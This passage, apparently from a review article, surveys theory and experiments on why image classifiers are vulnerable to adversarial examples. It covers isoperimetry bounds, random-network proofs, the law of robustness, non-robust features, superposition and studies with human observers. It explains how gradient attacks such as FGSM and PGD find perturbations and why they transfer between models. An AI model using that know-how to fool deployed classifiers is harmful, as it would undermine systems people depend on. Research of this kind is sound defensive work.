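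The theorem is general, but it counts any nearby change of label as an adversarial example, even if the correct label changes too. When the true boundary between two classes passes near most points, even a perfect classifier has "adversarial examples" that are correctly labeled members of the other class. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) distinguishes this definition from a stricter one, in which the model must be wrong about the altered input. It reports an earlier theorem that uses the stricter definition and shows that an attacker can raise the error rate on strings of n bits from 1% to 50% by changing on the order of √n bits. For example, a random string of 10,000 bits contains 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the errors are the 1% of strings with the most ones, a typical string is about 117 flips from an error, which is little more than 1% of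 its bits.

For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, Shafahi and colleagues bound the share of a class that is both correctly classified and safe from ℓ2 perturbations of length ε. It is at most

U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over all possible images. If two classes each filled half of that space evenly, U would be 2, and at most 0.06% of images could be safe at ε = 1. Real classes are far more concentrated. If the images of one MNIST digit occupied only half of each pixel's range, U would be 2⁷⁸⁴, and the bound would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 9.3, compared with a length of 7 for the FGSM perturbations on MNIST. The ℓ∞ version is weaker still, and in its basic form it guarantees nothing at 8/255 even for evenly spread classes.

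Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, tried to make the assumption about the data more realistic. They suppose that a generative model produces each image by applying a function g to d random normal numbers, called the latent vector. If g stretches distances by at most a factor L, and no class has more than half of the probability, then the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

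1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²)).

The proof applies an isoperimetric inequality to the latent vectors, with a flat boundary in place of the cap. Most latent vectors are near another class, and since g is smooth, moving a latent vector a short distance changes the image only slightly. At η = 2L the share is 83%. If L is 1 and the data are scaled so that a typical image has length √d, this η is 20% of that length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

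The same argument proves a result about transfer without assuming linearity. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, and no class is too large, a single perturbation can change both classifiers' answers on at least the share of images given above minus 2δ. This proves only that shared perturbations exist, and an attacker who perturbs an image until one network fails may well find a perturbation that doesn't fool the other.

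Fawzi and colleagues also compared the limit with actual networks, using a generator with 100 latent numbers. For CIFAR-10, they estimated that perturbations of at most 10% of the image's length must be able to change every classifier's answer on at least a quarter of images. An ordinary Wide ResNet reached this rate at 0.02% and an adversarially trained one at 0.2%, making them 500 and 50 times more sensitive than the theorem requires. Part of the gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness, because the gap was only about four- to sixfold in latent space, where that estimate isn't needed. Even so, the theorem doesn't explain most of these networks' sensitivity to ordinary pixel perturbations.

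### Input dimension and random weights

Some theorems avoid assumptions about the data and look at the weights instead. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from the random weights that a network has before training. Designers usually give the weights of a unit with d inputs a variance proportional to 1/d, so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack moves all d inputs in the worst direction, so its effect is proportional to

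ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

When the weights have variance 1/d and ε = 0.004, a linear unit's output shifts by about 0.18 on a CIFAR-10 image and 1.2 on an ImageNet photograph, while its ordinary output is about the same size on both. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that the shift would grow in proportion to d because they held the size of the weights fixed. Tanay and Griffin's objection that the clean score grows as fast as the shift doesn't apply to random weights, because positive and negative contributions to the clean score mostly cancel.

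Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the first-order vulnerability of a whole network grows in the same way, almost regardless of how its layers are connected. They assume independent random weights and rectified linear units that are off half the time. The proof adds up the contributions of all paths from a pixel to the output. A wider layer creates more paths but has smaller weights on each, and these effects cancel exactly.

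The proof doesn't cover trained networks, because training makes the weights depend on one another, so the team tested them experimentally. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels on each side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grew in proportion to √d. The enlarged images contain no new information, and a classifier could shrink them again. Shafahi and colleagues prove that copying pixels leaves the best achievable ℓ2 robustness unchanged, provided the perturbation budget grows with the image. The extra sensitivity must therefore come from the networks and their training, not from the number of pixels. Adversarial training largely removed it in both teams' experiments.

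Some proofs for random networks also go beyond first-order estimates. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) covers fully connected networks of rectified linear units with a fixed number of layers that get narrower towards the output. It proves that, with high probability, some perturbation of ℓ2 size about ‖x‖₂/√d changes such a network's answer on an input x of dimension d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The same distance arises for a random linear classifier. If its weights are standard normal, the score w·x is typically about as large as ‖x‖₂ and the weight vector has length about √d, so the boundary is about ‖x‖₂/√d away. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck and colleagues, 2021) proves that one gradient step is enough to find such a perturbation, even when the hidden layer is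 much wider than the input.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) obtains the same distance for convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at every position in an image. An earlier proof, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), required longer perturbations and did not show how to find them. Daniely and Mehalel assume a fixed number of layers whose widths do not grow much, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ordinary rectified linear unit. They prove that a single gradient step of bounded length flips the network's answer with probability at least 95%.

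A simplified version of the proof, in which the attacker follows the gradient continuously, needs three facts about a random network:

- its output at x has a size of at most a, where the sign is the answer;
- its gradient at x has a length of at least C;
- the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C.

The output therefore moves towards zero along the attacker's path at a rate of at least 2C/3. Over a distance of 2a/C it moves by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The last fact is hard to prove because it requires a limit on how much a random convolution can stretch an input. Daniely and Mehalel obtain one by splitting the input into frequencies, which a convolution processes separately.

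A random network classifies at chance, so these theorems describe a vulnerability to small perturbations that training has to remove. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found hints that training removes it only partly. Their trained networks had much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and the difference grew with √d. They suggest that networks may revert to their initial gradients away from the training images.

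### Fitting noisy labels smoothly

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit its training data without becoming steep. They consider n training examples with d input components and some random noise in the labels. A model with about n parameters can often fit all of the labels, noise included. Bubeck and Sellke proved that if it fits them better than the noise level allows, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

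√(nd/p),

where p is the number of parameters. To be smooth as well, a model needs about nd parameters, d times as many as it needs just to fit. For 50,000 images with 3,072 components, and ignoring constants, the bound is 55 for a model with 50,000 parameters, 10 for one with 1.5 million, and 1 for one with 154 million.

Concentration of measure is again the central step. In high dimensions, a smooth function is almost constant over random inputs. If its Lipschitz constant is L, its values vary by only about L/√d, and the probability that a particular such function fits the noise in n labels by chance is about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so for one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging this bound gives the law.

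The law assumes noisy labels, inputs that satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, and parameters of reasonable size. It also concerns the model's steepest slope anywhere, and a steep slope far from any real image may not help an attacker. Having nd parameters makes a smooth fit possible but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

### Training that settles on a fragile solution

Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that training can converge to a fragile network even when the same architecture could represent a robust one. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, trained on inputs that are nearly at right angles to one another. Researchers already knew that gradient training with the usual losses tends towards solutions that separate the classes by a given margin with small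 weights. This tendency is called implicit bias because the loss has no explicit term for it.

A linear example shows how small weights can leave a network vulnerable to small perturbations. Take 100 training inputs of length √d, all at right angles to each other, with labels of 1 and −1. The smallest weight vector that gives every input a score equal to its label is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, divided by d. Its length is √(100/d), so each input is √(d/100) from the boundary, a tenth of the input's own length. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training input would put the boundary 71% of an input's length away. A network can imitate this nearest-input classifier by giving each input its own hidden unit, but it can fit the labels with smaller weights by sharing units among many inputs. Vardi and colleagues prove that every solution satisfying the optimality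 conditions for small weights is vulnerable in this way. A single perturbation direction works against all the training inputs, and the perturbation needed shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

Spencer Frei and colleagues extended the argument to new data in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). When the data form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, the implicit bias of gradient training leads to networks that classify new examples well but are vulnerable to small ℓ2 perturbations, even though robust networks that fit the data exist.

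In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) found a related problem in linear regression. In their model, one informative direction determines the label, and d nuisance directions are unrelated to it. The learner has no prior information about which direction is informative, and it builds its predictor from a weighted sum of the training inputs, as gradient descent from zero does. The sum includes the inputs' nuisance components as well as the signal.

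A single training example with label 1 shows the effect. Suppose the informative component has a variance of 100 and there are 1,000 nuisance directions. Weighting the training input by 1/1,100 fits the label exactly but gives a test error of 0.83, hardly better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. The best weight, which is ten times larger, lowers the test error to 0.09 but predicts 10 for the training example, a squared error of 81. Ranade and Sahai use the term "benign misfitting" for cases like this, where the predictor has to fit its training data badly to do well on new data. The pattern persists over a range of larger sample sizes. With 50,000 nuisance directions, the best predictor needs about 15 examples to reach a test error of 0.25, while one that fits every label needs 500.

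The leftover nuisance component also makes the predictor sensitive. In the one-example case, an attacker can change the prediction by 1 with a perturbation of length 3.5 along the training example's nuisance component, which is about 11% of the typical length of a test input's nuisance component. A random perturbation of the same length changes the prediction by about 0.03. Neither perturbation changes the correct answer. Since the labels contain no noise, the law of robustness can't explain this sensitivity. A predictor that ignored the nuisance directions would be accurate and insensitive to such perturbations, but the training examples aren't enough to identify those directions. More examples reduce the sensitivity, though test error can become small well before the sensitivity does.

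### Natural images and human vision

Critics of the geometric theorems object that natural images are not distributed as the proofs assume, and that people seem to classify them correctly despite small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that image datasets leave most of the input space empty, and that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises. The sphere and cube theorems are therefore mathematically valid but do not explain why image classifiers fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that does not rule out robust classification of real images.

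Gilmer and colleagues supplied some of the best evidence for the objection themselves. They placed a hypothetical error region along a direction in which MNIST digits vary a lot, and it contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. Another region, along a direction with little variation, contained only 0.01% of the digits but was 0.084 away. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3. The error rate tightly limits the distance on a sphere, where all directions are alike, but barely limits it on MNIST, where the digits vary much more in some directions than in others.

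Shafahi and colleagues reply that the limits still depend on how widely a class is spread, and that some image collections may be spread widely enough for the limits to matter. They compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have almost as many components as CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10 was much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. This result fits their account, but CIFAR-10 is also harder to classify, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spread.

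The objection only partly affects the theorem about generated images. That theorem also applies to human vision, treated as a classifier. If photographs came from a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions, small perturbations would fool people too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust, no such generator can describe natural images. Their estimates for 100 latent dimensions are loose enough that people could still be robust.

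The random-weight theorems still hold, because they assume almost nothing about the images. Human robustness doesn't contradict them, since a person's visual system doesn't have random weights. Their limitation is that trained networks don't have random weights either. The law of robustness is weakened if images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, because the relevant d is then presumably much smaller, and so is the number of parameters required. Human robustness doesn't refute this law, which allows smooth solutions in a large enough model.

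Human robustness doesn't contradict the implicit-bias results either, since they show that a robust solution exists but training fails to find it. Their assumption that training inputs are nearly perpendicular is more doubtful, because photographs have much in common. But low-dimensional data can also make two-layer networks vulnerable, as Melamed and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023). When all training inputs lie in a linear subspace, each gradient step adds only combinations of those inputs to the first layer's weights. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting values, so an attacker can exploit it by moving the input off the subspace. Smaller starting weights or weight decay reduce the problem.

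## Experiments on why networks are sensitive

Theorems about random networks and idealised data do not establish what makes a trained image classifier sensitive. Experiments can test this more directly by changing a suspected cause and measuring whether the classifier becomes easier or harder to fool.

### Tilted boundaries

After objecting to the linear explanation, Tanay and Griffin proposed their own, which starts from directions in which images hardly vary. For example, the pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are nearly always black. A classifier can give such a direction a large weight without changing its answers on ordinary digits, but an attacker is free to alter an image along that direction. Geometrically, the decision boundary has tilted until it runs close alongside the data.

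They measure the tilt as the angle between a linear classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. In one of their calculations, the data have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes the predicted class for only 0.2% of the points but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

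To see what produces the tilt, Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s, varying only the strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights). The angle rose from about 4 degrees with the strongest penalty to 83 with the weakest. If the boundary passes midway between the average 3 and the average 7, a tilt of 83 degrees reduces its distance from each to an eighth of the maximum. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. With weaker regularisation, the classifiers fitted the training digits almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, and they could be fooled by faint perturbations that looked like noise, much like the one that fooled GoogLeNet.

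They also created strong adversarial examples for a linear classifier on their artificial problem, which had previously produced none. Half of each image in this problem is black or white, and the other half is noise. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than chance. A regularised classifier mostly ignored the noise images and tilted by 3 degrees, while an unregularised one memorised them and tilted by 87 degrees.

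All of these classifiers were linear. Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that deep networks overfit in a similar way, but one of their own results complicates this hypothesis. When they rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, the tilt was about 86 degrees. When they did the same with combinations of pixels (PCA whitening), it was almost exactly 90, and a perturbation with a length on the order of 10⁻¹⁸ changed the answer. Both classifiers, with error rates of 1.2% and 1.5%, made slightly fewer errors on test digits than those trained on raw pixels. So a classifier can be extremely sensitive without the rise in test error that normally indicates overfitting.

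### Counting linear pieces

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur tested the linear explanation by measuring how linear trained networks are. A network of rectified linear units is made of linear pieces, and a new piece begins wherever a unit switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exactly where these switches occur along the straight line from an image to its FGSM adversarial example. For instance, a first-layer unit that receives −1 at the image and 3 at the adversarial example switches on a quarter of the way along. They then repeated the calculation for each subsequent layer, within each piece found so far.

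The lines crossed many pieces. In normally trained networks, lines towards the FGSM image also crossed more pieces per unit of distance than lines towards an image with a random perturbation of the same size. The median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the excess is modest and about a quarter of the lines showed none. The gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

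This refutes the strict version of the linear explanation, in which an image and its adversarial example lie on the same linear piece. The 250% figure also counts against a looser version, in which there are many pieces but all have roughly the same slope. FGSM can still work, because its success depends only on the slope in the direction the attacker takes. Suppose the gradient starts with 784 entries of 0.01, and further along the line each entry has gone up or down by 0.025 at random. The gradient has then changed by 250% of its original length. But the slope along the FGSM direction is the sum of the entries, which was 7.84 and has typically changed by only 0.7, so the loss keeps rising almost as fast as before. Real gradients may not change at random like this, and comparing whole gradients doesn't show how straight the loss is along the attack direction.

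Another result fits poorly with any version of the linear explanation. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces, measured along the same lines, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested non-linear models as a way to resist attack. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust, robust training removes pieces, or something else causes both.

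### Predictive patterns that people don't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute networks' sensitivity to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget. In Fawzi and colleagues' images of bright lines, the line's orientation is a robust feature. The slight difference in overall brightness is useful but not robust, because an attacker can reverse it with a change too small to notice.

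Training a classifier for accuracy favours using both kinds. For example, two measurements might average 1 and 0.1 in the first class and −1 and −0.1 in the second, with independent normal variation and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Either measurement alone identifies the class 84% of the time. The best classifier weights the second ten times as heavily as the first and is right 92% of the time. But the average member of each class is only 0.2 from its boundary, compared with 1 for a classifier that ignores the second measurement. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general model of this type and prove that adversarial training makes the classifier act as though every measurement were noisier than it is, which mainly reduces its reliance on the ones with little variation.

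The example shows that non-robust features can cause adversarial examples. To show that they do so in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only these features were correctly associated with the labels. They started with a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a wrong target class and used PGD to perturb the image so that the network would classify it as that class. They limited the perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, which kept the new image almost identical in appearance to the original. Then they relabelled the image as the target class.

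In one version of the set, the target was always the next class in the list. Photographs of cats had the label "deer" and photographs of deer had the label "dog", so every label looked wrong to a person. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered test images with their correct labels. If the network had learned only what people see in the pictures, it would have called every deer a dog and scored close to zero. It was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second version, with targets chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3%. A network trained the same way on the original images reached 95.3%.

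On nine groups of ImageNet classes, the figures were 64.4% with the next class as target, 87.9% with random targets and 96.6% with the original images. (The groups are very uneven. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 underlying classes, so unless the test set was balanced, these figures mostly reflect how well the networks recognise dogs.)

The network learned to recognise some real cats although it never saw a correctly labelled one. The perturbations must have supplied whatever the images labelled "cat" had in common with real cats. Ilyas and colleagues infer that a perturbation towards "cat" contains patterns that occur in photographs of cats, and that ordinary networks rely on these patterns although people don't notice them. On this view, the first network was working properly when the attack fooled it, because it responded to patterns that are real evidence of a cat but are easy to fake.

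They also tried the reverse, removing the non-robust features from the data. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to x. They gave the new image the label of x. In principle, it contains the features that the robust network uses, while anything left over from the unrelated image has no connection with the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, unaltered and under ℓ2 attack.

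| Training images | Training method | Unaltered | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training therefore produced a fairly robust network when the images came from a robust one. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network's architecture differed from that of the network used to rebuild the images, so the images don't simply encode the old network's weights. They conclude that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. The effect is large at the smaller budget, but at 0.5 the new network has less than a third of the robust network's accuracy. The method also still requires adversarial training to produce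 the images.

### Replies to the feature account

Gabriel Goh, one of several researchers who replied in the journal *Distill*, pointed out that a perturbation towards "cat" may slightly strengthen features that people do see, such as a faint outline, and that a network could learn from those. He found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of test accuracy when the targets are random. When the target is the next class, the visible features point so consistently to the wrong label that learning from them lowers test accuracy. The 43.7% accuracy in that version is therefore better evidence than the higher accuracy with random targets.

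Goh also showed that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too loose. The sum of a useful, robust feature and a useless one that an attacker can change at will meets the definition, because it correlates with the label until someone attacks it. The attacker changes only the useless part, so the perturbation carries no information about any class. Ilyas and colleagues accept this criticism of the definition but reply that their new networks couldn't have learned anything from such perturbations.

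Preetum Nakkiran then constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others. A network trained on the relabelled images did not learn to classify ordinary ones, so some adversarial examples carry no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their experiments don't rule out other causes, and claim only that non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Nakkiran's construction doesn't show what share of the examples found by ordinary attacks belongs to each kind, because he set out to make bugs.

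### Features that share directions

The experiments with relabelled images show what networks respond to, but not how the response arises inside them. One proposed explanation involves how networks store features. Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 perpendicular directions. If it represents 100 features, some of their directions can't be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates others. This arrangement is called superposition, and the unwanted activation is called interference.

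Superposition does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose that a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and that the attacker can move every feature by 0.1. Moving the target feature directly shifts it by 0.1, and moving the other 50, each in the helpful direction, shifts it by another 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear score, with features in place of pixels. It would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since the 50 features need not be related to the target or to one another.

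Nelson Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled and closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. They were hesitant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, made a stronger case that superposition causes adversarial examples. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. They controlled superposition by varying how often features appear in the data. The network doesn't use superposition when every feature is always present, and it packs in more features as they become rarer. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped at the point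 where features pair up in exactly opposite directions.

Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs under attack, which confounds the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make the networks look more robust. They also tested the reverse, whether making networks more robust changes superposition. Adversarial training on the same data reduced the number of features per dimension, and in one pair of networks, the one trained without it had about twice as much interference. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition can't be the only factor. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlapping directions also affects robustness.

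Nobody knows how to directly change or measure superposition in a full-sized network. For ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis estimated it from the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time. The error should be higher when more features overlap. It was lower for networks adversarially trained against larger perturbations. In the last stage, the autoencoder used an average of 126 features for a clean image and 351 for one attacked with PGD, which fits the idea that attackers activate many features at once. However, the average for FGSM images was only 128.

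Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of anything other than a drop in superposition that would lower the autoencoder's error. But under the feature account, that drop could be a by-product of robustness. If adversarial training teaches a network to discard non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, so superposition falls. The experiment would give the same result whether reduced interference made the network robust or merely accompanied robustness.

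Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which the right answer is always known. Each input has one block of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. After an attack, they recompute the sums to check that the correct class hasn't changed, a check that isn't possible with photographs. Their networks are linear and have fewer hidden dimensions than classes. With enough dimensions, a network could compute every sum exactly, and a perturbation could then change its answer only by changing the correct class. Adversarial examples on this task can therefore result directly from compression, and the networks had them despite accuracies above 95%.

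To move the network from class j to class k, the best ℓ2 perturbation changes the inputs for each class i in proportion to

wᵢ · (w_k − w_j),

where w is a class's direction in the hidden layer. If the directions were perpendicular, only the inputs for j and k would change. With overlap, the attacker also gains by changing the inputs for unrelated classes. Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with 0 for random perturbations. The close match is less impressive than it sounds. In a linear network the formula is simply the gradient of the score difference, and PGD follows gradients, so the two could hardly have disagreed by much.

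Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, with a narrow layer inserted before the final scores. They report that successful attacks had the structure their theory predicts, and they also tested a version without the narrow layer. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and as a complement to the other explanations.

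### Which accounts fit together, and what they predict about transfer

A boundary can tilt because tilting improves accuracy or because it fits noise in the training set. Much of the apparent conflict between boundary tilting and non-robust features comes from treating these two reasons as one. Ilyas and colleagues reject the tilting account because it blames overfitting, whereas their relabelled images taught a network to classify new photographs. But Tanay and Griffin also allow for a tilt that improves accuracy. In the example with two measurements, the best classifier tilts by 79 degrees because the second measurement varies little and predicts the class well. This measurement is a non-robust feature, and using it tilts the boundary. A tilt that only fits noise would instead produce something like Nakkiran's bugs.

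Superposition is compatible with both, since it describes how a network stores features, not where they come from. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features and that a second network can learn from these combinations, which would explain the results with relabelled images. The approximate version of the linear explanation is also compatible with both, because it describes how small contributions add up, whatever they consist of. Only the strict version, which assumes a single linear piece, is clearly wrong.

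The accounts differ more in what they predict about transfer. Under the linear explanation, an attack transfers when two models have learned similar weights. If the cause is overfitting, attacks should transfer best between networks that share training images, because each training sample has its own noise. The 2013 experiment with split data partly supports this, since the enlarged perturbations transferred much better between networks trained on the same half. But even across halves, they did far more damage than random noise, so the attack must depend partly on something the two samples share.

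Non-robust features would be common to both, because they belong to the kind of image and not to a particular sample. Even *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which challenges the feature account, says that it explains transfer well. Ilyas and colleagues tested the prediction by training five architectures on the relabelled images made with the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from these images. A correlation across five architectures is weak evidence, and a general resemblance to the ResNet-50 could produce both results. Nakkiran's perturbations also fit this pattern, since they neither transferred nor taught a network anything useful.

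Under superposition, two networks may learn the same features but pack them into different directions, in which case an attack that exploits one network's interference should fail on the other. In their artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues found that transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. They argue that correlations in the training data push networks towards similar arrangements, which would explain why attacks often transfer between image classifiers trained by different people.

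## Experiments with human observers

A classifier that gives the same answer to every image is useless, even though no perturbation can change its answer. Sensitivity is a fault only when the output responds to a change that shouldn't matter, and deciding which changes matter requires a standard. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that some tasks have a standard that doesn't depend on human opinion, such as deciding whether a number is prime. For images, the standard is usually human judgement, because a perturbed photograph no longer records a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave the original image. This assumes, as does using a perturbation budget, that the right answer hasn't changed. Experiments with people can test that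 assumption and show whether people share any of the networks' sensitivity.

### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues expected any effect on people to be subtle, so they made the task hard by showing each photograph for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns. The 38 participants pressed one of two buttons to classify the photograph as a cat or dog, a spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session. The researchers generated the perturbations by attacking ten ImageNet networks at once, with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the eye. The perturbations had a size of 32 on the 0–255 brightness scale, which is four times the standard CIFAR-10 limit and large enough to see.

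As a control, participants saw photographs with the perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same size and texture but hardly affects networks. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. In the sessions with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, apparently from the same data. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in errors over the control, and an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.66, meaning that the average difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation.

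In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. In all three groups of sessions, people chose the attacker's target more than half the time, which would not happen if the perturbation only made the picture harder to see.

Obscured detail may still explain part of the increase in errors. When 50 other people classified the cats and dogs with no time limit, they got 13.5% of the attacked images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. This result also casts some doubt on Elsayed and colleagues' conclusion that the images mislead people only when their time is limited. They based that conclusion mostly on inspecting the images and on an email survey of 13 participants.

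### Unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the perturbations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. People rarely misnamed such images, even at 16 steps, so asking them to name each image would have revealed little. Participants instead saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

| The two versions | Participants | Preference for the version networks favoured, above 50% (95% interval) |
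|---|---|---|
| A cat perturbed to be more cat-like to networks, and one perturbed to be less so | 389 | 3–5 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5–7 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and towards "truck" | 389 | 5–7 points |

Cats and trucks are examples; each experiment used four classes or pairs of classes. In the last experiment, people's choices between the same two images changed with the question, so they can't have been simply picking the sharper or less distorted image.

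The effect was reliable but small. At 2 brightness steps, Cohen's d was between 0.18 and 0.20 in all three experiments. In the last experiment, people's choices matched the attack's prediction 52% of the time. The choices of a network not used to make the perturbations matched it 85.3% of the time, which is about 18 times as far above chance. Inattention explains very little of this gap, because even if a tenth of the human answers had been random guesses, the rate for the rest would have been only 52.2%.

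Earlier studies disagreed about whether people respond to adversarial images as networks do. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could predict a network's label for many kinds of image, including collages and television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, made easier by the short list of possible answers. It reports that agreement fell to near chance with better controls. Subtle perturbations of one photograph leave less room for such guesses. The later experiments suggest that people are faintly sensitive to some of the non-robust features that networks use, although a forced choice can't show that anyone would identify a picture of an omelette as a cat.

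### Noticing that an image has changed

A person can notice a perturbation without changing their mind about what the image shows. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been tampered with. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four attacked with ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but they spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. They had seen examples beforehand and saw each bird five times, so an unsuspecting viewer would presumably notice less.

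Redgrave and Czajka also attacked a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way to identify the birds. At a budget of 1/255, where people hardly ever see the changes, its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 0.15%. At 8/255, people can usually see the perturbation in photographs of this size, but it looks like faint static and doesn't change which bird is shown.

### Changes that a model should not ignore

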